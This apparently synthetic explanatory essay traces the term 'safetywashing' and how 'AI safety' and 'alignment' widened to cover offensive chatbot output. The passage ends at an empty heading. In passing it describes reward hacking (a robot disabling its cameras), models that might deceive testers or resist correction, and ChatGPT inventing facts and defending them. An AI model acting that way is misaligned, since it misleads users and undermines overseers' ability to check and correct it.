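# Safetywashing: how the labels “AI safety” and “alignment” came to cover offensive content, and what that does to work on catastrophic risk

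## What safetywashing means and what it is said to damage

Safetywashing means presenting a project, product or paper as contributing more to AI safety than it does. The word comes from "greenwashing", the term for misleading claims to be environmentally friendly. It spread among people who fear that AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, and who saw companies describe building more powerful systems as safety work.

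Critics now also apply the term "safetywashing" to AI companies' use of "safety" for both keeping a chatbot from insulting its users and keeping it from helping someone make a biological weapon. They argue that work on insults is easier and more visible, and that it earns companies credit for a problem it does not address.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing*, a short July 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, took its main example from the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature the preserve. His source was a book hostile to corporate environmentalism, and he warned in a footnote that the claim might be misleading.

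Reporting from the time broadly supports his account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chevron Does* (1988), the company was running six commercials in a campaign that cost $4.4 million a year. One showed the two fenced acres at its El Segundo refinery where the endangered El Segundo Blue butterfly lived. That January, Chevron had agreed to pay $1.5 million in penalties for illegally dumping pollutants from the same refinery into Santa Monica Bay. A Chevron manager responded that the company had put $22 million into new facilities for storm runoff and that the lawsuit did not take away from the good news. The butterfly habitat was real, so if the advertisement misled viewers, it did so by omission.

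Scholl's other example is the card in a hotel bathroom that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that these cards do the environment a little good on balance, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He also suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities cost less. An exaggerated impression of the benefit is therefore enough to count as washing in his sense, even if the people involved are sincere and the product does some good.

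Scholl then turned to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It was attracting money and attention, and he expected more and more people to misrepresent themselves or their projects "as more alignment-friendly than they are". He proposed the name "safetywashing" because a practice is easier to notice, and so to avoid, once it has a name.

Scholl gave one example, a company that had recently launched to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program operates another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. As Scholl understood the argument, the project would collect feedback about people's preferences and let AI systems take the actions people wish they could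 take. He guessed that it would do more harm than good, but he had read only the company's website and had not spoken to anyone there.

Scholl did not name the company, but his description fits Adept, a start-up that announced in April 2022 that it was training a model to use every software tool and API. *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022), a blog post from that month, quotes Adept's launch text, which has nearly the same phrase about the safest path. Adept also gave a reason that Scholl did not mention, which was that its models were narrower in scope than giant language models, making it "easier to mitigate issues with bias". If Scholl meant Adept, concern about biased output was already part of the case for a safe route to general intelligence.

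The word may be older than the post. One reader commented that people in AI ethics, the field concerned with discrimination and accountability, used "safety-washing" a lot in 2018. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and found little, and the reader thought most of those conversations were on Twitter and Slack. This is one person's memory, but it is plausible because AI ethics already had a similar term, "ethics-washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions.

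Critics on the ethics side also distrust the word "safety". Some think that companies hide behind it, just as some people who worry about extinction think that companies hide behind talk of bias. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarises research on companies that favour procedural words such as "safety" and "trust" over the language of justice. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) caution scholars of human-computer interaction against legitimising corporate framings of safety, and ask them to emphasise accountability, equity and justice.

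### How the practice works

In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published *Beware safety-washing* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. She had drafted it before she noticed Scholl's post, and her definition is somewhat wider than his. She defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when that isn't true.

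The motive she describes is commercial. More people have come to believe that powerful AI is dangerous, so companies want to look careful. Real care is hard and may cost a great deal, so a company has reason to overstate how much of it there is. Vaintrob lists several ways to do so:

- choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on that;
- say "safety" and mean other qualities that the public might want in an AI, "like un-biased and not-hateful";
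- set up a safety team and feature it in the media, but give it little power;
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

(The last item sits oddly with her definition, since a company that mocks a danger is hardly pretending to guard against it.)

She expected four kinds of harm: terms lose their meaning and people lose track of what matters; people work for or fund harmful companies because they do not know better; everyone feels safer than they are; and a company that already enjoys public approval has less reason to do the expensive work. Her examples come mostly from food and climate, such as a campaigner who persuades groups to eat local produce and wrongly concludes that things are improving. She offered no measurements for AI, said she was not an expert, and guessed that fighting safety-washing was not the best use of most people's time. Her remedies included narrower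 terms such as "existential safety" and outside certification like that for humanely raised meat, though she thought companies might learn to game the certification.

The comparison with greenwashing is weak in one respect: nobody can measure how much a laboratory has done to prevent a catastrophe the way an inspector can measure what a refinery discharges into a bay. Researchers also disagree about which work helps. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy might spend her days reducing errors in medical chatbots and correctly say that she makes AI safer. Accusing her of safetywashing only restates the disagreement. A fair accusation has to identify a claim about catastrophic risk that the accused made or knowingly encouraged and that the work does not support.

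### Four basic terms

**Catastrophic risk** is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the scale at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A model that guided a small group through engineering a contagious pathogen would pose such a risk. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

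**Content harms** come from the text or images a model produces. Examples include an image generator drawing every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, or a chatbot answering a question with a slur. A society can survive and correct these harms, but they still matter. A woman whose classmates circulate a fabricated sexual image of her suffers whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. Popular chatbots already spread stereotypes to millions of people, while an AI catastrophe remains a forecast. The dispute over safetywashing is about labels and how effort is divided, so a person can think the shared label is a mistake and still want more work on content harms.

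**Preference training** adjusts a model using ratings of its answers. Suppose a user asks how to comfort a grieving friend. The model writes two replies, and a human rater (or another AI model) picks the kinder one. Training on many such comparisons makes the model's replies more like the ones the raters chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The procedure pushes a model towards whatever the score rewards, good or bad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting responses. While cleaning up code, they mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward, the number that marks an output as good or bad, and overnight the model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text. The output was a content harm, but the paper uses the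 story as a small example of the accidents that could be catastrophic with a stronger system.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers can use it to make a model refuse to give a nerve agent recipe or to tell a racist joke. The same engineers may do both kinds of work with the same tools, which is one innocent reason the two share a label.

### Capability work and content work

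Scholl described safetywashing as presenting capability work as safety work. Capability means what a system can do, such as reason, plan or write code. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a method that improves a model's reasoning. A company could advertise it as better adherence to human values by arguing that humans prefer correct reasoning, although its main effect would be to make the model more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the word in this sense and look for the problem statistically in benchmark scores.

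Vaintrob's list also includes a different case, in which content-harm work is sold as catastrophic-risk work. The work may be real, useful and accurately reported, and the public may still misunderstand what it protects them from. In 2007 the consultancy TerraChoice described the same pattern in environmental marketing as the "hidden trade-off", in which a seller calls a product green because of a few narrow attributes and ignores larger environmental harms. An AI company would do the same if it announced a "safer" model, reported that it produced fewer slurs, and left readers to assume that someone had also checked whether the model could help with weapons.

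Many organisations put both kinds of work in the same team, budget line or conference track. This grouping does not require misleading anyone, so it is not safetywashing by Scholl's or Vaintrob's definition. Critics say it still does damage, a claim that needs its own evidence.

A single technique can make a model both less offensive and more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that companies commonly fine-tune their models to satisfy user preferences, which makes toxic language, a common measure of safety, less likely. But users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same process improves planning and coding and, in their view, makes the model far more dangerous. They infer this from what users prefer, not from an experiment. A company that published only the toxicity figures would accurately describe the change in content but omit the gains in capability. Hendrycks and colleagues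 propose measuring safety and capability together, and counting as progress only what improves safety relative to capability.

### Three alleged damages, and what would test them

**Dilution** is the claim that when a label covers more concerns, the most serious of them gets less attention, money or clarity. A falling share of researchers working on catastrophic risk does not prove this, because their number may still be growing. If a field grows from ten researchers, all working on catastrophic risk, to fifty, of whom fifteen do, the share falls from 100% to 30% even though five more people work on the problem. A critic has to show that there would have been more than fifteen without the shared label. Good evidence would be a funder that set money aside for catastrophic risk and spent it on content filters, or a company that moved staff from one to the other. Budgets that rise together would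 count against the claim, as would researchers who start with work on bias and later move to catastrophic risk. Clarity is easier to check, by asking officials or voters what they think "AI safety" means and seeing whether their answers leave out catastrophe.

**Irrelevant research** is the complaint that people who want to prevent a catastrophe end up working on problems that have no bearing on one. Laboratories can test this by applying a method that reduces offensive output and measuring whether the model also becomes less likely to deceive its operators or help with an attack, while tracking any change in capability. The complaint has merit for that method if only the offensive output changes, but not if the other behaviors also improve or if studying offensive output reveals how models come to behave badly in general. The complaint also depends on the researcher's goal, so it does not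 apply to someone who set out to make a chatbot less sexist and succeeded.

**Reputation laundering** means using cheap or irrelevant safety work to appear responsible about catastrophic risk. A critic who alleges it needs evidence for each of three steps: the company publicises the work, an audience concludes that the company is careful about catastrophe, and the company benefits through lighter regulation, easier hiring or more customers.

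The evidence offered most often concerns the gap between what companies promise and what they do. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. No company scored above a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. This supports the charge that the promises were less reliable than they seemed. It also shows that at least one audience remains unconvinced by the companies, and it does not connect their reputation to their work on offensive content.

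A company may be able to safetywash without doing any content work. Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, a Turkish newspaper column from September 2026, applies "safety-washing" to AI companies' own warnings about catastrophe. An executive who says his product could threaten humanity looks responsible to the public and also tells investors how powerful the product is. The columnist would judge companies by how much growth, speed and profit they give up to reduce the risk, which is a sensible test for content work too.

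Legal duties may produce better evidence. The law firm Cooley (2026) says New York's RAISE Act will require developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a safety framework and regularly send the regulator confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements in what they send. A regulator could then compare a company's private assessment with its public image, though outsiders might learn the result only if it led to a court case.

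Courts may also have to decide what a company's safety claims led people to believe. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children, according to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's summary of press reports. No court has tested the allegations. If the states win, they will have shown that a safety claim misled consumers about ChatGPT, but not that such claims also reassured anyone about catastrophic risk.

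## How “AI safety” came to cover offensive language

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit he helped to found, feared that a machine smarter than humans might escape human control. At first they called their subject “Friendly AI” rather than “AI safety”, and they meant the whole technical problem of building a powerful system that people could direct and survive. One person who wrote of MIRI as “we” in a later online discussion recalled that “Friendly” made this sound like the narrower task of giving machines kind values, and that the institute wanted a more neutral term.

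Two neutral terms, “AI safety” and “AI alignment”, caught on at about the same time, and both now also cover whether a chatbot says offensive things. David Krueger, who has long researched existential risk, recounted their history in two blog posts. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (Krueger, 2026) dates the adoption of “AI safety” to around 2015. He views the adoption as an effort to make research on existential risk respectable by widening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. His example is a 2016 paper.

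### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system when its designers make certain mistakes. The designers might choose the wrong objective function (the score that the system learns to maximise), take too little care over how it learns, or slip up elsewhere in building it. The paper lists five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

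- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping, and one of them is to put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
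- **Robustness to distributional shift.** It learned to clean in an office and now works in a factory, where the same habits may be dangerous.

In the first two cases, the designers wrote down the wrong objective. In the third, they know the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. The last two come from the learning process, when a system acts on too little experience or the wrong kind.

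This definition sets no minimum size of harm, so both a broken vase and a blackout count as accidents. Amodei and colleagues chose small examples on purpose. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and they thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They also expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI systems took on more important work.

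Treating small and large harms as one technical problem has a drawback, which appears in the discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One proposed remedy is to penalise a robot for its "empowerment", a measure in bits of how precisely it can control its future surroundings. Suppose a robot can press, or not press, a button that cuts the power to a million houses. With two options, its empowerment through that button is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that can put a mug on any of eight shelves has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so it would receive the larger penalty. Amodei and colleagues use the button example themselves and conclude that the idea as written would not quite work.

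Offensive language is not among the five problems. The paper strongly supports work on fairness, privacy and security but treats these as a different class of problem. It also plays down systems that only give recommendations, “such as speech systems”, because they can usually do less damage than systems that control industrial machinery. By that standard, a chatbot that used offensive language would have been a marginal case.

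Two months later Amodei was using an offensive output as an example of a safety problem. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded him in conversation with Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei twice brought up Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of people of colour as gorillas. It was one of the failures that had drawn him to the subject, and he also offered it as a case of distributional shift. The software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people, and it guessed at unfamiliar faces when it should have been cautious. Distributional shift is one of the paper's five problems, and the paper sorts failures by what went wrong in the engineering, so an insulting label could count as a safety problem without anyone changing the definition.

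### Whether the aim was legitimacy

Krueger's account of the motive fits how Google presented the paper. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion “very hypothetical and speculative” and said that concerns needed to be grounded in real machine-learning research.

The paper gained respectability, which may have been its aim. Amodei told Baum that journalists had welcomed a group of serious engineers after so many stories about killer robots. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and an outspoken critic of long-term fears about AI, told one reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. People who worried about extinction also liked the paper, because reward hacking in a system more powerful than humans closely resembles what they feared.

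Amodei also gave a motive unrelated to respectability. He had worked on speech recognisers that nearly matched people on clean recordings of unaccented Americans but failed badly on accents and background noise. He wanted problems he could test, fix and test again, and he hoped the results would improve understanding of the longer-term ones. He described this as a tactical disagreement with “the AI safety community”, by which he meant people who worried about extreme scenarios. So in August 2016 Amodei was still using the term in the narrow sense, even though he was lead author on the paper that is supposed to have widened it.

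Other papers kept using the narrow sense for years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence and names *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper.

Krueger was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed. He recalls that his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described his own work as AI safety without adding the word “existential”. Krueger takes this as a sign that the broader label had partly succeeded, since it let people with different worries work under one name. It also meant that outsiders could not tell from the title “AI safety researcher” whether someone worked on extinction. The anecdote rests on Krueger's memory of how Gal described his work, and it doesn't show whether the institute did less work on catastrophic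 risk as a result.

### “Alignment” widens as well

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that “AI safety” had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, but that “AI alignment”, a more specific term, had overtaken it. People used the newer term for the hard problem of building a system whose goals match its makers' closely enough that they can hand over power to it without regretting it.

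The person who recalled MIRI's dislike of “Friendly AI” also said that the institute had worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce “AI alignment”, but that the two sides meant different things by it. MIRI wanted a name for the whole task of getting good outcomes from powerful AI. Russell, and later the researcher Paul Christiano, used the term to refer to what the system is trying to do. On this account, the term was already ambiguous before companies began selling chatbots.

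In his second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger dates the big change to GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. It could translate, but it did not follow instructions, so a user who wanted the French for “apple” did best to type a short list that paired “strawberry” with “fraise” and “orange” with “orange” and ended with “apple” and a blank. The model would probably fill in “pomme”. Developers then used alignment techniques, such as preference training, to make the model act as though it wanted to help, which turned it into a product.

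Alignment had gone from an obscure research problem to a commercial one. According to Krueger, AI researchers began to use “alignment” to mean getting language models to do what we want. He thinks this differs from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can fail at a task simply because it doesn't know how to do it. The phrase also leaves open who “we” are. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to answer correctly, follow instructions and avoid insulting customers, and work on all three could now count as alignment. Krueger says that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models. Christiano, who had helped establish the narrower meaning, warned in 2022 that people annoyed by inoffensive chatbots might turn against alignment research as a whole.

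For some people, “AI safety” and “alignment” have since swapped connotations. A researcher recently told Krueger, “I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff”. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

He lists several confusions that follow from the looser use of “alignment”:

- A developer who calls a model aligned usually means that it seems so. Whether anyone can verify this is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance and thinks may be harder.
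- “Aligned” sounds like a yes-or-no property. Every current model misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is too much.
- A translation app that does as it is told is aligned in a modest sense. An agent that runs your affairs without asking would need to share your values far more closely.
- Methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, which might deceive their testers or work in quite different ways.
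- A perfectly aligned system still serves somebody, and that could be a company that cares only about profit or a group planning a coup.

He says all of these make the situation look better than it is. He does not name anyone the word has misled, so his argument is about what the word could lead people to think. The argument is reasonable, because someone who hears that a company has “aligned” its chatbot, and then finds the chatbot polite, has confirmed the claim in the only sense she can check.

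### New names for the gravest risk

People worried about extinction responded by using more specific terms. Krueger says they popularised “existential safety”, which he shortens to “x-safety”, to fight a dilution of “AI safety” that had seemed useful a few years before. Others used the joke term “notkilleveryoneism” to make clear that they didn't mean offensive language. One forum commenter who wanted a hard distinction between existential risk and corporate censorship thought the word was too ridiculous to spread. It was also too silly for people who wanted officials to listen to them.

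People used to mark the difference by speaking of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that these terms grouped work on discrimination with work on self-driving cars, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and that they implied existential risk was far away. Häggström (2024) also makes the second objection in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Many forecasts of transformative AI had shrunk from decades to single-digit years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts expected it within the decade.

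Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, uses both names in his title and describes the difference as mainly one of emphasis. He says AI ethics deals with present systems and issues such as bias, privacy, deepfakes and energy use, while AI safety concentrates on existential risk. Many insiders distinguish the two this way, but outsiders often miss the difference. Häggström gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted in a talk that only months earlier he had thought “AI ethics” and “AI safety” were more or less synonymous, so a legislator could think so too.

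### Political motives and laboratory habits

Some people suspect that their own colleagues blurred the labels on purpose. In an online discussion of why the public confuses AI safety with corporate censorship, one participant alleged that people worried about extinction deliberately present smaller harms as the same problem. The alleged reward was political capital with the left, which the participant described as generally hostile to technology. There were four examples:

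- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had tried to argue that near-term and long-term harms from AI are the same.
- AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, had published an article on the risks of AI that went through about a dozen left-wing concerns before it reached the possibility of an AI takeover.
- The US executive order on AI of 2023 was largely about discrimination and bias.
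- Safety staff at OpenAI had blurred existential safety with brand safety (protecting a company from embarrassment by its own product) because this gave them more influence inside the organisation.

One participant made these claims without evidence, saying that finding links for all of them would be too much work. The first looks overstated. Häggström cites a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of Cambridge, as an example of writing that stresses grey areas and continuities between the two fields, which is a much weaker claim than that the harms are the same. The order of topics in a course article proves little about why its writers chose it. The claim about OpenAI is the most serious because it accuses employees of misdescribing their work for advantage, and nobody in the discussion gave a name or document to support it.

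Another participant partly disagreed, saying that teams concerned with existential risk did develop RLHF, but that mostly different people decide in detail what a chatbot may not say. Someone else replied that companies had still immediately used the alignment teams' practical results to restrict content. If both are right, the two kinds of work have more tools than staff in common.

The supposed alliance with the left is doubtful too. The essay *the devil you know*, about the American tech right, describes AI safety advocates as perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology of that movement's opponents. Some people in AI safety say they avoid alliances with the left because these would make safety a partisan cause. A group with few allies on the left might still have wanted more, but the allegation needs evidence of what particular people intended, and so far it has none.

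A participant with experience of AI research offered a more innocent explanation. A researcher who thinks alignment is important cannot test the extinction of humanity, so she tests something like it in a toy environment or on a small model. In her paper, she justifies the experiment by describing the long-term harm. Psychologists do much the same when they want to understand the nature of the mind but only have the budget to study twenty undergraduates. Other academics know how to discount these broad justifications. But AI researchers make many of the decisions at important companies, so the habit spreads to business, where a “long-term safety research” team can work mostly on small, immediate problems without anyone finding it odd.

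This explanation has some documentary support, unlike the political one. Amodei told Baum nearly the same thing in 2016, when he spoke of working on problems he could study empirically and hoping they would bear on the distant ones. The explanation also accounts for the popularity of offensive language as a subject, because researchers can produce it on demand, count it and publish graphs showing its decline, none of which they can do with a loss of human control.

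Opponents later used the shared label against AI safety. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with “wokeness” and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The early work on racial and gender bias made that easier. He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which ought to have made bias a concern for both parties. He is not sure how well the attack has worked, though it led some people to rebrand their work as “AI security”. He does not think confusion over the term “AI safety” has harmed the debate too badly, and he worries more about the term “alignment”.

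### Whether catastrophe had the word first

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that recent discussion has narrowed AI safety to existential risk and perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering on reliable systems. People who say the term has been diluted assume the opposite, that “AI safety” began as a name for catastrophic risk and later took in other concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that the narrowing will make researchers with other motives feel shut out, lead the public to think that safety is only about doomsday, and cause people who reject the doomsday forecasts to resist safety measures in general.

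To find out what AI safety research covers, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning “safe”, “robust” or “align”, and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by looking for papers related to eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe algorithms, or that applied only to one narrow use.

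They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on blurred pictures or wrongly labelled data. Lack of monitoring was second, and includes research on understanding what happens inside a model. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covers agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, along with a few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Some other work on misaligned goals fell under lack of control enforcement. The number of publications had grown since 2016.

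The review shows that a large body of ordinary engineering research fits under the name "AI safety". It cannot show who used the name first, because its results depended partly on the search terms. A paper could qualify by using the word "robust" if it gave a safety motive, yet much research on robustness has no connection with the people who call themselves the AI safety community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which host much of the discussion of catastrophic risk. They acknowledge this and ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

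The review also gives little support for counting offensive language as AI safety. None of the eight types is about what a chatbot says to its users, though the discussion at the end mentions biases in AI systems. The review classified papers by where the risk comes from, and its search ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Besides work on catastrophic risk, the search mostly found work by engineers trying to stop systems from failing.

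*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, which predates AI safety and underlies the engineering standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury and serious psychological damage such as trauma.

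They argue that the concept has since undergone what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls “concept creep”, in which words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, “bullying” meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning then widened *horizontally* to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning a colleague or sending threats online, and *vertically* to milder conduct, including acts that were neither deliberate nor repeated.

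According to Fearnley and Habli, “safety” in AI has expanded both horizontally and vertically. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as a hiring system that marks down women, as well as existential risk. Vertically, it has extended down from trauma to low mood and general emotional wellbeing. Offensive language was included on grounds of emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who argued in 2024 that safety benchmarks should cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because of possible effects on mental wellbeing. They think the technology drives much of this expansion, since a chatbot, unlike a power station, can flatter a lonely teenager.

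On this view, catastrophic risk is as much a later addition to “safety” as bias is, so people who focus on it cannot complain that others have taken over their term. The argument is stronger for the word “safety”, which engineers certainly used first, than for the phrase “AI safety”. Krueger's thesis, Amodei's remark about “the AI safety community” and the 2021 definition all suggest that many people who used the whole phrase as the name of a field meant extinction or something close to it. Fearnley and Habli rely on well-chosen examples and do not count how often people used the term in each sense from year to year.

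Treating existential risk as a new kind of harm is also odd. Death is the first thing that safety engineers try to prevent, and a system that helped to cause a pandemic would be unsafe by their traditional standard. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. That reply is fair for permanent disempowerment, but much less so for mass death. An insult that leaves nobody traumatised falls below the traditional threshold for harm. The engineers' definition therefore includes at least some catastrophic risks and excludes most offensive language, although it would include a chatbot that drove a user to a breakdown.

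Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the creep is good or bad on the whole, but they see two benefits. The first is that a broader idea of safety makes developers look at more of the ways a system can do harm, how those harms interact, and what trade-offs they must make. The second is that once "safety" can mean many things, developers have to state in their safety cases which meanings they have considered. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, and most safety cases still deal with physical harm.

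Fearnley and Habli first describe disagreements over the field's purpose. Some researchers who work on safe systems reject the philosophy behind existential risk and dislike being associated with it, while other critics think the word "safety" has been stretched too far. After Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said the closing declaration had stretched safety to “pretty much all values under the sun”. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the US agency that protects workers from physical injury to also handle discrimination and redundancies. Fearnley and Habli take two worries from these remarks, that the field will have too much to do and that its name will lose any definite meaning. They add a third from Ren and colleagues, that conflating safety with other good qualities makes it harder to choose the right tests or notice trade-offs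 between those qualities.

They recommend that researchers, companies and officials state which conception of safety they are using. A chatbot's safety case could do this in a few lines by listing abusive language and help with biological weapons separately, with evidence for each. A company that had tested only for abusive language would have to leave the entry on biological weapons blank.

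## ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion 2.0: alignment seen as censorship

Many people first encountered alignment when a chatbot refused their request. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, it often answered crude or contentious requests with a polite explanation of why a language model could not comply. OpenAI had produced this behaviour with preference training, a technique from alignment research, so users could easily conclude that alignment meant stopping a chatbot from saying certain things.

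### How raters' choices become refusals

Jessica Dai describes the procedure in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. It has four steps:

1. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text. It can answer questions, but it may swear at the user while doing so.
2. The model writes two replies to the same request. A person (for ChatGPT) or another AI model (for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude) picks the reply that seems more helpful, harmless and honest.
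3. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts what a rater would pick.
4. The preference model scores new replies, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind that score well.

The preference model saves labour. Ideally, Dai writes, developers would ask all eight billion people on earth about every possible reply.

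The preference model gives each reply a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is two points higher, it is about 88%. If raters keep choosing a refusal over an insult, training raises the refusal's score and lowers the insult's until the predictions match the choices.

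A comparison records which reply the rater preferred, but not why. Suppose one user asks for a racist joke and another asks how to make a nerve agent. For each request, the model drafts one reply that complies and one that refuses, and the rater picks the refusal. The two comparisons have the same form, and training on them makes both the joke and the recipe less likely. The effect also spreads to similar cases, so a model trained against racist remarks will probably make fewer sexist ones.

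A plain comparison also doesn't record how much worse the losing reply was, so a joke in poor taste and a recipe for mass murder can carry equal weight. Developers can compensate by collecting more comparisons about weapons or giving raters stricter instructions, but they have to decide for themselves which topics deserve the effort.

### Christiano's warning

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022), Paul Christiano, who had earlier led the alignment team at OpenAI, argued for separating the technique from the choice of what to use it for. He still used "alignment" in his narrow sense, in which a system tries to do what its designers want. He worked on it mainly because he thought that without it AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he put the total risk at around 10–20%.

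ChatGPT was already misaligned by this definition, in undramatic ways. It made up facts and often defended them when a user objected. Chatbots also said offensive things or helped people break the law, against the wishes of the companies that designed them. Christiano thought such failures were useful to study. He was especially interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once they made claims that people could not check.

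If researchers solved alignment, Christiano argued, a developer could decide whether its system wrote sexual stories or gave opinions on current politics. One company might allow both and another neither, and each would have succeeded at alignment. Customers would choose between the companies, and legislators would decide what to restrict. Christiano had personal views on these matters but did not think an alignment researcher's job was to push for them. He wanted to push developers on only one decision, which was not to build and deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

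He worried about what would happen if companies used alignment to make extremely cautious, inoffensive products and people then held these up as its key successes. Anyone who found the products irritating might come to think that alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and might oppose all alignment work. He did not accuse any company of a mistake, and said he didn't envy people who had to decide how a chatbot should behave while anyone could test it as often as they liked.

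At least one commenter under the post already thought this way. They wrote that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, so quickly that no one had noticed, and asked whether anybody still cared about extinction. Christiano replied that most people in the field cared more about long-term risks, and that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger concern than political correctness. Another reader wanted OpenAI to state prominently in ChatGPT's interface that the model was aligned to raters OpenAI had selected, so that users could be angry with OpenAI rather than with the idea of steering a model, which they might need for models of their own.

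The distinction is sound but hard for the public to make, because users see only the finished chatbot, which combines the technique with the company's policy. Even two sympathetic readers misunderstood the title, taking it to mean that alignment had little to do with present-day problems. Stephen Casper shared the worry about a backlash but disputed that idea in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*.

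### Early signs of a backlash

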